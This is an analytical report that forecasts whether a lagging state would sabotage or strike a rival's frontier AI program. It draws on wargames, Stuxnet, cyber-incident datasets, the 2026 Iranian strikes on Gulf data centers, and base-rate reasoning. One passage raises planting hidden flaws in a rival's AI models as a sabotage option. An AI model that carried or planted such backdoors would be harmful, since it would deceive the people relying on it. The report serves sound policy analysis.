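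The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI program has nothing quite like a first working bomb. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. The Cipher Brief's critic denies that any single threshold would bring a decisive advantage.

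A laggard can have a reason to attack even without knowing a completion date. A 10% yearly chance of suddenly losing 0.6 equals, on average, a certain loss of 0.06 a year. A laggard that was steadily losing more than that would have the same incentive to act, provided it couldn't recover the loss by attacking later.

A state considering a preventive attack is less likely to face a clear deadline with AI than with nuclear weapons. Attacking a rival becomes much more dangerous once it has a bomb, so a state that wants to act must do so before then. Attacking the United States or China is already dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. If the balance shifts gradually, the state that is behind might still be able to disrupt the leader's program next year, which makes waiting less risky. The leader would also have more time to offer concessions.

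Bas and Coe's logic fits AI better if automated research suddenly makes the leader much stronger, because the laggard would then face something like a deadline. But according to AI Frontiers, spying and sabotage probably couldn't work fast enough if superintelligence emerged within days. Delaney considers an unexpected jump unlikely because progress has been fairly steady. The model therefore predicts an attack most clearly if the transition takes months or years, which is Delaney's middle range.

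### Simulated decisions

No government has yet faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to make it in games. RAND designed one called Breakwater to study whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry, either to secure a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The possible attacks include military force and cyberattacks.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors would turn to such attacks, what makes the race more or less stable, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect leaders' behavior and willingness to take risks. The last question bears directly on the second and fourth beliefs. RAND presents its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They may help explain why an attack could happen, but they are not suited to estimating how often one would.

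In another game, Intelligence Rising, which has run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while advanced AI develops. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading side from deploying "radically transformative AI". This is some evidence that people who accept the first two beliefs will consider an attack. But a game about transformative AI encourages its players to take the idea seriously, and real leaders might not.

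Players facing the same scenario can also disagree about the danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the apparent development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought remained, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought being first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack. Real advisers could be similarly divided, and a leader's choice might depend on which of them were present.

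Strategists have long used games to study nuclear war because no two states have fought one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the games' value lies partly in showing how players reach their decisions, especially when researchers run a game only once or twice. But one or two runs are a weak basis for forecasting, because they can't show whether an attack is likely or merely possible. Players may also attack to keep the game interesting, a reason real leaders don't have.

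Researchers can partly address these problems by using experienced players and changing one condition at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of how AI affects crises between nuclear powers, recruited people with at least ten years of national security experience and varied how much they knew. A similar experiment could give some players clear evidence of a rival's AI progress and others only satellite images of its data centers, then compare how often each group attacked.

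AI players could allow much larger experiments. According to another article in War on the Rocks, they can play hundreds of games in hours, whereas people might play dozens over several months. That many games would precisely measure how a particular AI model plays, but the model might risk nuclear war much more or less readily than the leaders of China or the United States would.

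## Does a low rate of war imply a low rate of sabotage?

Skeptics mostly cite the rarity of war, but MAIM begins with covert action. The rarity of war limits how common sabotage can be only if sabotage often leads to war. Suppose preventive war follows 5% of serious power shifts, about the risk over a 30-year rivalry at a yearly rate of 0.17%, and that all of these wars begin with sabotage. The table shows how many of the power shifts could have involved sabotage.

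| Chance that sabotage leads to war | Largest possible share of power shifts with sabotage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

If only half of the wars began with sabotage, these limits would be half as high. A skeptic who thinks sabotage would usually escalate can therefore treat the rarity of war as evidence that sabotage is rare too. Someone who thinks escalation is unlikely learns very little from counting wars and has to look at the record of sabotage itself.

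### The sabotage of Iran's nuclear program

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The malware changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malware had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

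David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together. Neither government has formally admitted it, but most specialists accept his account.

Estimates of the delay range from about two years to almost nothing. Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that any setback was temporary, because Iran's enrichment capacity continued to grow. She also argued that the attack may have taught Iran to protect its plants better. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran lost many centrifuges but soon replaced them, and nobody knows how many it would have been running without the attack.

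Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Iran killed four scientists and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran the country's atomic energy organization. Outsiders dispute whether the first victim, the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, worked on the nuclear program. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies considered the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blames Israel for these killings, and most outside analysts agree. Israel has not formally accepted responsibility, and the United States denied any involvement in the January 2012 killing.

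It is even harder to say how long these killings delayed Iran, because public estimates seldom separate their effect from that of the other sabotage. Losing an experienced manager can slow a project, and the danger may discourage others from joining. But American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, so Fakhrizadeh's death may have delayed little ongoing work.

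Sabotage may also have strengthened Iran's determination. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20%. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. But Iran had been exceeding the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement since 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, so sabotage was not the only cause.

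This campaign is good evidence that states can sabotage a program for years without open war over it. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the first open strikes on Iran's nuclear plants. But the attackers were stronger than Iran, whereas a state that was behind in AI would be sabotaging a stronger, nuclear-armed state.

### Cyberattacks between rival states

Iran is one famous case, so a forecaster also needs to know how often states damage their rivals' systems in general. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) lists publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, written by the dataset's creators, breaks down 433 incidents as follows, with counts calculated from the percentages.

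| Type of operation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 61% | 264 |
| Disruption, such as knocking a website offline | 28% | 121 |
| Degradation, meaning more serious damage to a system | 10.7% | 46 |

The 46 serious attacks amount to about two a year across all the rivalries. Over the same period, no major power started a preventive war against another. But probably few of the attacks were attempts to stop a rival's rise, so they are better evidence that states are willing to damage each other's systems than that they do so for preventive reasons.

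Most of the harm was modest. The researchers rate severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes mass deaths. They gave 115 incidents a 4 and a few a 5 or 6, and none scored higher. Victims made concessions in only 2.8% of incidents. That is discouraging for MAIM as a policy, which depends on the leader slowing down, although spies seldom want concessions.

The rules for inclusion affect these figures. An incident must involve two rival states, which excludes ordinary crime, and one operation can include many separate attacks. Each entry is supported by a news article and a technical report, and several people check the coding. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) counts 429 incidents and concludes that people tend to exaggerate the use and impact of cyber operations. *How We Stopped Worrying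 about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) had already criticized such exaggeration. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) lists more incidents, 2,889 up to May 2024, partly because it is not limited to rival states.

No dataset built from public sources can include an attack that nobody noticed, and a saboteur who corrupted a training run would hope that the victim mistook the damage for a fault. If the DCID contains one in five espionage operations but half of all disruption and degradation attacks, the true share of degradation would be about 6%. If it instead contains half of the espionage and disruption but only one in five degradation attacks, because victims mistook the rest for faults, the true share would be 23%.

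The researchers' main findings do not include a rate of military retaliation. There appears to be no well-documented case from those years of a state answering a rival state's cyberattack with an open military strike. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state and the two sides were already exchanging fire. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause but settled for expelling Iranian diplomats, according to the Modern War Institute.

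Public opinion may make military retaliation less likely. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack than to a physical attack with the same effects.

This is more reassuring if many past attacks resemble the sabotage of a frontier AI program. The table assumes that no incident in any group led to a military strike. For each group, it gives the highest rate of retaliation that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no strikes.

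| Incidents treated as comparable | Number | Highest plausible rate of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| All disruption and degradation | 167 | 2% |
| Degradation only | 46 | 6% |
| A handful of the most serious attacks | 5 | 45% |

The first two rows are somewhat reassuring for a laggard planning to spoil one training run. The last row is more relevant to a laggard planning to disable a project that the leader considers vital to its security, and it leaves the danger almost unknown. Some attacks also go unnoticed and so draw no retaliation, which makes the risk per attack lower than the risk per discovered attack.

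### Data centers in the war with Iran

Iran's strikes on three Amazon data centers in March 2026 caused far more damage than most cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, and customers including several large banks reported disruptions.

Iran's claim that the sites supported American military work is plausible. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But nobody has shown that the strikes affected military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the United States keeps classified workloads at home, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data.

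The evidence for later attacks is weaker.

- Around April 1, a strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited by Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Bahrain's government confirmed an Iranian attack and a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company.
- In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the site had been offline for months anyway.
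- The Guards claimed another strike there soon afterward. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* explains that Iran considers any site the American military uses for strikes on Iran a legitimate target.

None of these reasons concerns the pace of AI research, and neither do the conditions Iran attached to its threats. In April it threatened to destroy Stargate's Abu Dhabi data center if the United States attacked Iranian power plants (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened American companies' data centers in the region if President Trump resumed military action, and predicted an economic crisis worse than 1929 (Stephen N R, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, 2026). A state with a preventive motive would more likely demand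 that a developer stop training better models.

A wartime strike on a data center is weak evidence that the attacker wants to slow AI progress, because a state at war has many other reasons to attack one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that Iran wants to slow AI progress, and that Iran would attack with a probability of 90% if it had that aim and 80% if it didn't. An attack should then raise the forecaster's 5% estimate only to 5.6%.

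The sites were also poor targets for slowing AI. They were cloud facilities, which tend to be far smaller than AI data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Most frontier development takes place in the United States, far from Iran's drones. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that analysts consulted by CNN expected sustained strikes on Gulf data centers to seriously harm the region but not the American economy.

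The strikes still show how long physical damage can last. More than six months later, Amazon had restored just five services at each of the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain locations, and at least 130 remained disrupted at each. Commercial customers could move their data elsewhere, so their work was interrupted for less time than the services at the damaged site.

The strikes may also make future attacks harder. The Emirates are likely to replace a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of smaller sites, and are considering air defenses and underground buildings, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The war had nothing to do with AI rivalry, but it has given at least one government a reason to fortify its data centers, something MAIM's proponents want states to avoid.

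A war over Taiwan could bring much larger attacks of this kind. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that such a war could easily begin before either the United States or China takes AGI seriously. The two countries might then attack each other's chip factories and data centers. The post, written by a self-described non-expert on China, cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. A war could therefore delay AI development for a long time, even if nobody intended it to.

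### Does sabotage replace war or lead to it?

One view is that sabotage keeps war rare by giving frightened states a less dangerous option. Stuxnet provides some support for this. The New York Times reported in 2009 that President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request the year before for bombs suited to attacking Natanz, and had told Israeli leaders about covert efforts against Iran's nuclear program. David Sanger later wrote that one purpose of Stuxnet was to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes but went ahead with a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

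Iran's case gives little support to the opposite view, that sabotage begins an escalation to war. Iran did respond to the attacks on its program, but its responses fell far short of war. American officials blamed it for cyberattacks that disrupted American banks in 2012 and 2013, and Israel blamed it for bombings aimed at Israeli diplomats in February 2012. Israel attacked Iran openly in 2025, but by then Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and weakened air defenses, which probably explain the timing better than Stuxnet does.

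Both views can be partly right. Suppose that in 100 rivalries, frightened states would start 10 wars if sabotage were impossible. When sabotage is possible, they choose it over war in 8 of those 10 rivalries, and they also use it in 30 others where they would otherwise have done nothing. If sabotage leads to war in 5% of these 38 rivalries, there are about 4 wars in total (2 + 38 × 0.05). If it leads to war in 40% of them, there are about 17. The total stays at 10 if the rate is about 21% (8 ÷ 38).

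Past cyberattacks seem to have led to escalation well below 21% of the time, which supports the first view for minor sabotage. An attack that deprived the leader of a decisive advantage might provoke a much stronger response. Delaney expects a laggard to begin with small attacks that would show the leader the laggard's red lines and leave time to negotiate, but this approach only works if the leader notices the attacks.

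Sabotage might also only postpone an open attack. Covert methods slowed Iran's nuclear program but did not end it, and Israel turned to bombing when it thought time was running out. Israeli officials said their agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against its air defenses as the 2025 war began. A state could similarly use access it first gained for sabotage to help prepare a strike. Maness and colleagues describe cyber operations partly as complements to larger campaigns of coercion.

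A laggard in AI might run out of covert options sooner than Israel did. If sabotage delayed the leader by three months, and the laggard expected the leader to gain a decisive lead within a year, the laggard would soon face the same choice again, and the leader would now be on guard.

### What would count as success for the MAIM forecast

Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Many acts of sabotage would fall well short of that, so a forecaster has to decide in advance which events would confirm the forecast.

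| Event | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A rival steals a model | Neither sabotage nor deterrence, since the program keeps running |
| An attempt to damage a program fails | The claim that rivals will try |
| Sabotage ruins a training run, which the developer soon repeats | The claim that sabotage will happen, but not that it will work |
| Sabotage delays the leading country by six months | Delaney's claim of an effective attack |
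| The leader slows down because it fears sabotage | The claim that the threat deters |
| A state bombs data centers in a war over something else | None of these, unless it also meant to slow AI |

The stricter tests can be much harder to meet. Suppose a training run takes three months, so an attacker must ruin two in a row to cause a six-month delay. If the attacker has a 50% chance of ruining the first and then, because the developer is on guard, a 25% chance of ruining the second, the chance of a six-month delay is only 12.5%. Two analysts who agreed on all of this could still forecast 50% and 12.5% if one counted any ruined run as sabotage and the other counted only a six-month delay.

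Sabotage can also delay a company by more than it delays the company's country. If it set the leading American developer back eight months while a second American developer was two months behind, the American frontier would slip by only two months. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to hit both companies or damage something they shared, such as their supply of chips.

Sabotage could succeed without causing a visible delay. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them for sensitive military work. The models would appear on schedule, but the United States would gain less power from them.

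Even with a clear definition of sabotage, it may take time to establish whether it has occurred. Researchers found Stuxnet months after it had damaged centrifuges, and its makers have still not formally admitted responsibility. A forecast that covert sabotage will occur by 2030 could therefore come true in 2029 and still look wrong at the deadline.

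## How much should the historical rate count in a forecast?

The historical rate comes mostly from states facing ordinary shifts in power, and there is very little evidence about states that expected to lose everything. The rate is therefore a good guide to what a lagging state will do only if its leaders see the shift as ordinary. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely leaders are to expect permanent defeat, and what they would do if they did.

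### The reference class problem

A Chinese attack on an American AI program would belong to many classes of event, including attacks by one major power on another, attacks on nuclear-armed states, attacks on high-technology programs, and attacks by states that fear decline. Each class has its own historical rate, and the data alone can't show which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is why the same history can yield a rate of 0.17% per year for each pair of major powers and 38% for each rivalry on Allison's list.

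Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises under more than one interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster who is 10% confident of an attack still needs a reason for choosing 10% rather than 40%, and that reason will usually involve past cases. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek's argument and concludes that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence.

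*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can group drivers by age, car or town and check which grouping best predicts accidents. Nobody can run that check on races to superintelligence, because no such race has finished.

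A traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest class is nuclear-armed states watching a nuclear-armed rival approach a decisive AI lead, and it contains no completed cases. Widening it to great powers that considered attacking a rival's nuclear program gives three cases. Widening it to all pairs of major powers gives about 3,000 pair-years, but most involve states with little reason to fight.

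A forecaster has to judge which features of a case change the chance of an attack. Nuclear weapons on both sides almost certainly do, which is a reason to give little weight to wars before 1945. Whether the target is a reactor or a data center probably matters less.

### Why start from a base rate at all?

Specialists are bad at predicting wars. Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that no known method can reliably predict when wars will break out, and that the most important judgments in international politics tend to be the most subjective. Experts overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003, and many dismissed or failed to foresee the Arab Spring and the rise of the Islamic State.

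A persuasive account of why a state must attack is also suspect on theoretical grounds. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions said to cause war must also exist among states that stay at peace. Otherwise, states could tell which opponents they were about to fight and act on that knowledge, for instance by settling. So even when every condition for an attack is present, an analyst should expect some such cases to end peacefully. This reasoning best fits wars caused by uncertainty, because a commitment problem can produce a war that both sides see coming.

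But uncertainty can also restrain states that face commitment problems. In standard models, states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that the standard models predict too much war. Commitment problems still cause some wars in its model, but a laggard unsure how far behind it will fall has less reason to risk a preventive war than the inequality in earlier sections implies.

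Starting from a base rate also forces forecasters to state how much they think AI changes the risk of attack. A yearly rate of 0.17% compounds to about 1.7% over ten years. The table converts that 1.7% to odds and multiplies them by how much more likely a forecaster thinks an attack is in an AI race than in an average pair-year.

| Increase in the odds because of AI | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|
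| None | 1.7% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 10 times | 15% |
| 50 times | 46% |

A 46% forecast of war implies that an AI race multiplies the historical odds by 50. That is possible, since most pair-years involve no serious power shift, but it needs a much stronger argument than a fivefold increase does.

### When the cause is new

One objection to using the historical rate is that a new cause can make it irrelevant. Nuclear weapons may have done this. Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, and a forecaster who relied on the earlier rate would have expected more preventive wars after 1945 than occurred. But nuclear weapons probably made attacks rarer. If AI is unprecedented, that is a reason to widen the range of a forecast, but raising the forecast requires a separate argument about how AI would change the incentives to attack.

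Skeptics can add that past leaders also thought their situation was unprecedented. Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require a war, and Soviet defense minister Grechko reportedly wanted to end the Chinese threat for good in 1969. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union launched a preventive war. The historical rate therefore already includes cases in which leaders believed their situation was different.

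Suppose leaders called a power shift unprecedented in 10 of 40 past rivalries, and attacked in 2 of those 10 and in 2 of the other 30. Learning that Chinese leaders describe AI this way should raise a forecaster's estimate of an attack from 10% (4 of 40) to 20% (2 of 10). If leaders had said the same in all 40 rivalries, hearing it again should not change the estimate.

Leaders act on what they believe, so it doesn't matter much that some of those earlier leaders were wrong. The reply is weaker on whether they believed the same thing. A leader can think a danger is new without expecting to be at a rival's mercy forever. American officials in 1964 thought a Chinese bomb would change little, and British leaders in the 1930s expected to catch up with Germany. Their restraint is poor evidence about how a state would act if it expected a rival's advance to change a lot and did not expect to catch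 up.

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 came closer to expecting permanent decline, and both fought, but neither faced a nuclear-armed opponent. Eisenhower did and chose not to attack, but he led the stronger side and had less to fear from waiting. None of these cases combines an expectation of permanent defeat with an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The skeptics' reply shows that alarm often doesn't lead to an attack, but not what a state would do if it faced both conditions.

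### Learning from a few cases

If an attack has never happened in a class of cases, its observed rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that it is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to avoid that mistake. After S attacks in T cases, it puts the chance of an attack in the next case at

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The estimate is 1/7, or about 14%, with no attacks in 5 comparable cases, and 1/18, or about 6%, with none in 16. The next table compares these estimates with the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no attacks. It also includes the Rule of Three, which approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of cases.

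| Cases with no attack | Laplace's rule | Upper limit, exact | Upper limit, Rule of Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 14% | 45% | 60% |
| 16 | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 6% |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes the shortcut as very accurate for large samples, but the table shows that it works badly with only three cases. Even the exact limits are so loose that five cases without an attack cannot rule out an attack rate of two in five.

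Laplace's rule depends on a prior, which is what a forecaster assumes before looking at any cases. Zabell (1989) explains that the rule follows if the cases are independent and every possible rate of attack is equally likely beforehand. With no cases, the rule gives a 50% chance of an attack. A 90% rate of attack is also assumed to be as plausible as a 1% rate, which is hard to defend for attacks between nuclear powers. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the rule follows from assuming near ignorance about the rate and does not justify that assumption. Laplace used the rule to estimate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, but someone who understands the physics of the sun has much better evidence than a count of past sunrises.

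A forecaster who already thinks attacks are rare could start as if they had seen one attack in 20 cases. Adding 5 peaceful cases would give a 4% chance of attack (1/25), compared with 14% under Laplace's rule. Adding 16 instead would give about 3% (1/36), compared with 6%. With 5 cases, the choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of more than three, so the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's assumptions.

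### What counts as one case?

Laplace's rule can also give different answers from the same evidence, depending on how a forecaster divides up time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the past ten years count as one case, and 48% if they count as ten yearly cases.

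Their solution is to model events as arriving at an unknown rate over continuous time. If S events have occurred in a fixed period of T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For the earthquakes, this gives 50% whether the forecaster measures time in years or days. The formula still adds one imaginary event to the real ones, because a prior that favors no particular unit of time gives no usable answer when nothing has happened yet. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the extra event makes the estimate too high when there are good reasons to expect an event to be rare and the observation period is short.

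The formula gives one pair of major powers a 1% chance of a preventive war over the next ten years (10/975), based on roughly 965 pair-years since 1945 without one. It gives about 11% (10/91) when applied to the 81 calendar years since 1945, but that is the chance of a preventive war between any two major powers. Using the 11% for the United States and China alone would overstate the risk implied by the record.

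### Why related cases count for less

Past cases are also less informative if they share causes. The three great-power rivalries in which one side considered attacking the other's nuclear program involved only the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and each country appears in two of them. Officials could also learn from earlier decisions. When U.S. officials debated attacking China's program in the 1960s, they had the precedent of not having attacked the Soviet program in the 1940s.

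A common approximation treats n related cases as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. Putting that smaller number into Laplace's rule gives these estimates:

| Cases with no attack | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 12% | 20% |

If the correlation between cases is 0.3, 16 peaceful cases provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more would barely help. Nobody has measured the correlation for preventive attacks, so the table only illustrates how much correlation can weaken the apparent evidence.

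If the cause shared by the past cases also applies to AI, those cases deserve more weight. If fear of nuclear retaliation explains all the restraint since 1945, for example, the record is a good guide to how a laggard that still has that fear would behave, but a poor guide to how states would behave without it. The record is harder to apply to a laggard that expects AI to defeat its arsenal soon, because it might want to attack before then even though its opponent could still retaliate.

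### Attacks that never had to happen

Attacks can also be rare because the threat of them is strong, since fear of preventive war can keep states from making military investments their rivals can see. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid power shifts come from such investment, which a state can choose not to make, rather than from economic growth outside its control.

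This creates a selection problem because programs that would have provoked an attack tend to be missing from the record. The hypothetical worlds below have the same number of attacks.

| | Strong threat | Weak threat |
|---|---|---|
| States that consider a program | 100 | 100 |
| States that go ahead | 10 | 100 |
| States attacked | 5 | 5 |
| Rate per state that considers a program | 5% | 5% |
| Rate per program that goes ahead | 50% | 5% |

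The number of attacks alone does not distinguish these worlds. The last row gives the rate that matters to a leader already building advanced AI, and calculating it requires knowing how many states went ahead. The nuclear record helps somewhat, since about 20 states actively pursued nuclear weapons and rivals openly attacked four of them. That rate is closer to the one in the weak-threat world, but it leaves out states that gave up before they started.

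There is little sign that the threat of attack has deterred AI programs. Construction and planning of American AI infrastructure boomed in 2025, according to Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier…* (2025), a forecasting question about data centers planned for completion by 2030. Under Debs and Monteiro's model, such visible investment suggests the leader does not expect an attack.

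That inference is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Private companies build most of the data centers and expect to profit from them, so they may pay little attention to a danger that falls mainly on the country. Commercial AI growth also resembles the economic growth that Debs and Monteiro distinguish from military investment, because a government cannot easily stop it to reassure a rival. And rivals may have made no threat so far because they don't yet consider the American lead decisive.

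Secrecy could become more important later, because outsiders have trouble detecting algorithmic progress. A leader deterred from building larger data centers might put more effort into hidden research, and a suspicious laggard might then attack on weak evidence. If so, what happens during the visible construction boom would be a poor guide to this later period, which matters most.

### An illustrative estimate

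The evidence about beliefs and the evidence about behavior can go into the same forecast. Take the chance that China will openly attack an American frontier AI program within ten years, by a limited strike or a war, in order to stop the United States from pulling ahead. If b is the chance that China's leaders come to believe the American lead is decisive, a is the chance that they attack given that belief, and r is the chance that they attack without it, the total is

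b × a + (1 − b) × r

With b = 30%, a = 40% and r = 2%, the total is 13.4% (12% + 1.4%). All three inputs are illustrative, and the next table varies them one at a time.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total | Help from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe the lead is decisive (b = 30%) | 10% | 5.8% | 60% | 24.8% | Almost none |
| They attack given that belief (a = 40%) | 10% | 4.4% | 70% | 22.4% | A little, from a few imperfect cases |
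| They attack without that belief (r = 2%) | 1% | 12.7% | 5% | 15.5% | Fairly good |

The historical rate enters this formula mainly through r. The 2% used for r is close to the ten-year rate of 1.7% derived from past preventive wars between major powers, though that rate leaves out limited strikes and comes entirely from wars before the nuclear age. This 2% applies in 70% of the possible situations but contributes only 1.4 of the forecast's 13.4 percentage points, so proving that r is exactly 2% would still leave most of the forecast undecided.

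History also provides some evidence about a, but the estimate depends on the reference class. Laplace's rule applied to the three great-power nuclear rivalries gives 20%, which would lower the total to 7.4%. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 suggest a much higher figure. The bargaining model can't determine a either, because a real government would be unsure how far it was going to fall behind. A forecaster could reasonably choose any value of a from 10% to 70%.

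The value of b depends on future AI progress and on how Chinese leaders interpret it. There is little public evidence about their current views, which could change quickly after a breakthrough. Using Delaney's 70% estimate for a similar belief would raise the total to about 29%, but he assumes that the United States develops superintelligence alone. A ten-year forecast also has to allow for the chance that no such lead appears within that period.

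Changing b and a together affects the total more than changing either alone. The total is 2.8% if both are 10%, and about 43% if b is 60% and a is 70%. Burdette and Demelash call the probability of a preventive war low in absolute terms but give no number, so it is unclear whether 13% would contradict them.

Averaging the inputs separately can also mislead. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 50% chance that Chinese leaders come to believe the lead is decisive, but they have little time to prepare, so they attack in only 20% of those cases. If it is slow, the chance that they come to believe this is only 10%, but they attack in 60% of those cases. The averages are still 30% and 40%, but the chance that they believe it and attack is 8%, not the 12% you get by multiplying the averages. With r at 2%, the total falls from 13.4% to 9.4%.

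Including covert sabotage would raise *a*, and probably *r* as well, because a laggard would have a less dangerous way to act. If *a* were 70% and *r* were 10%, for example, the total would be 28%. The record of preventive wars can't be used to check either figure.

### Public forecasts

Prediction platforms have hosted several related questions, but none of those found for this report matches the event in the example. Most of the figures come from Manifold, where people trade with play money and some markets have only a few traders. Prices are as of the dates given.

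Manifold's market *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* stood at 68% on May 9, 2026. To count, a strike must target a data center specifically and must not be part of an existing conflict in which "lots of things, including datacenters" are hit. The market's creator added that condition after traders pointed out that a strike in the Ukraine war might already qualify. It seems to exclude Iran's March strikes on Amazon's data centers, which Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes as a response to the American operation against Iran.

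Traders then disagreed about whether the April strike on Sharif University counted. One argued that it did because reports singled out the computing center, and that a strike on a data center would almost never happen outside a wider conflict. Others replied that strikes on data centers in Ukraine had not counted. The 68% may therefore partly reflect doubts about how the creator would rule. If traders saw a 40% chance that the Sharif strike would count, their estimate for a new qualifying strike was only about 47% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.47 ≈ 0.68).

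Four other questions cover a wider range of events:

- Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7% on June 13, 2026. Any attacker with any motive could satisfy it. Ukraine's October strikes on Russian data centers may have done so, depending on whether those sites count as AI data centers.
- Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89% on April 19, 2026. The attacker need not be a state, and a serious attempt that fails also counts.
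- Manifold's *Will any advanced AI chip fabs or their key supply chains be…*, which asks about severe and deliberate physical damage by 2028, stood at 25% on the same day. The damage must set chip production back by more than a month, but rogue employees could cause it.
- Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* had a community forecast of 10% on December 24, 2024, from 37 forecasters. A page by will_aldred (2024), a Metaculus user, listed the same question at 8% on November 9, 2025. A world war could start for reasons unrelated to AI.

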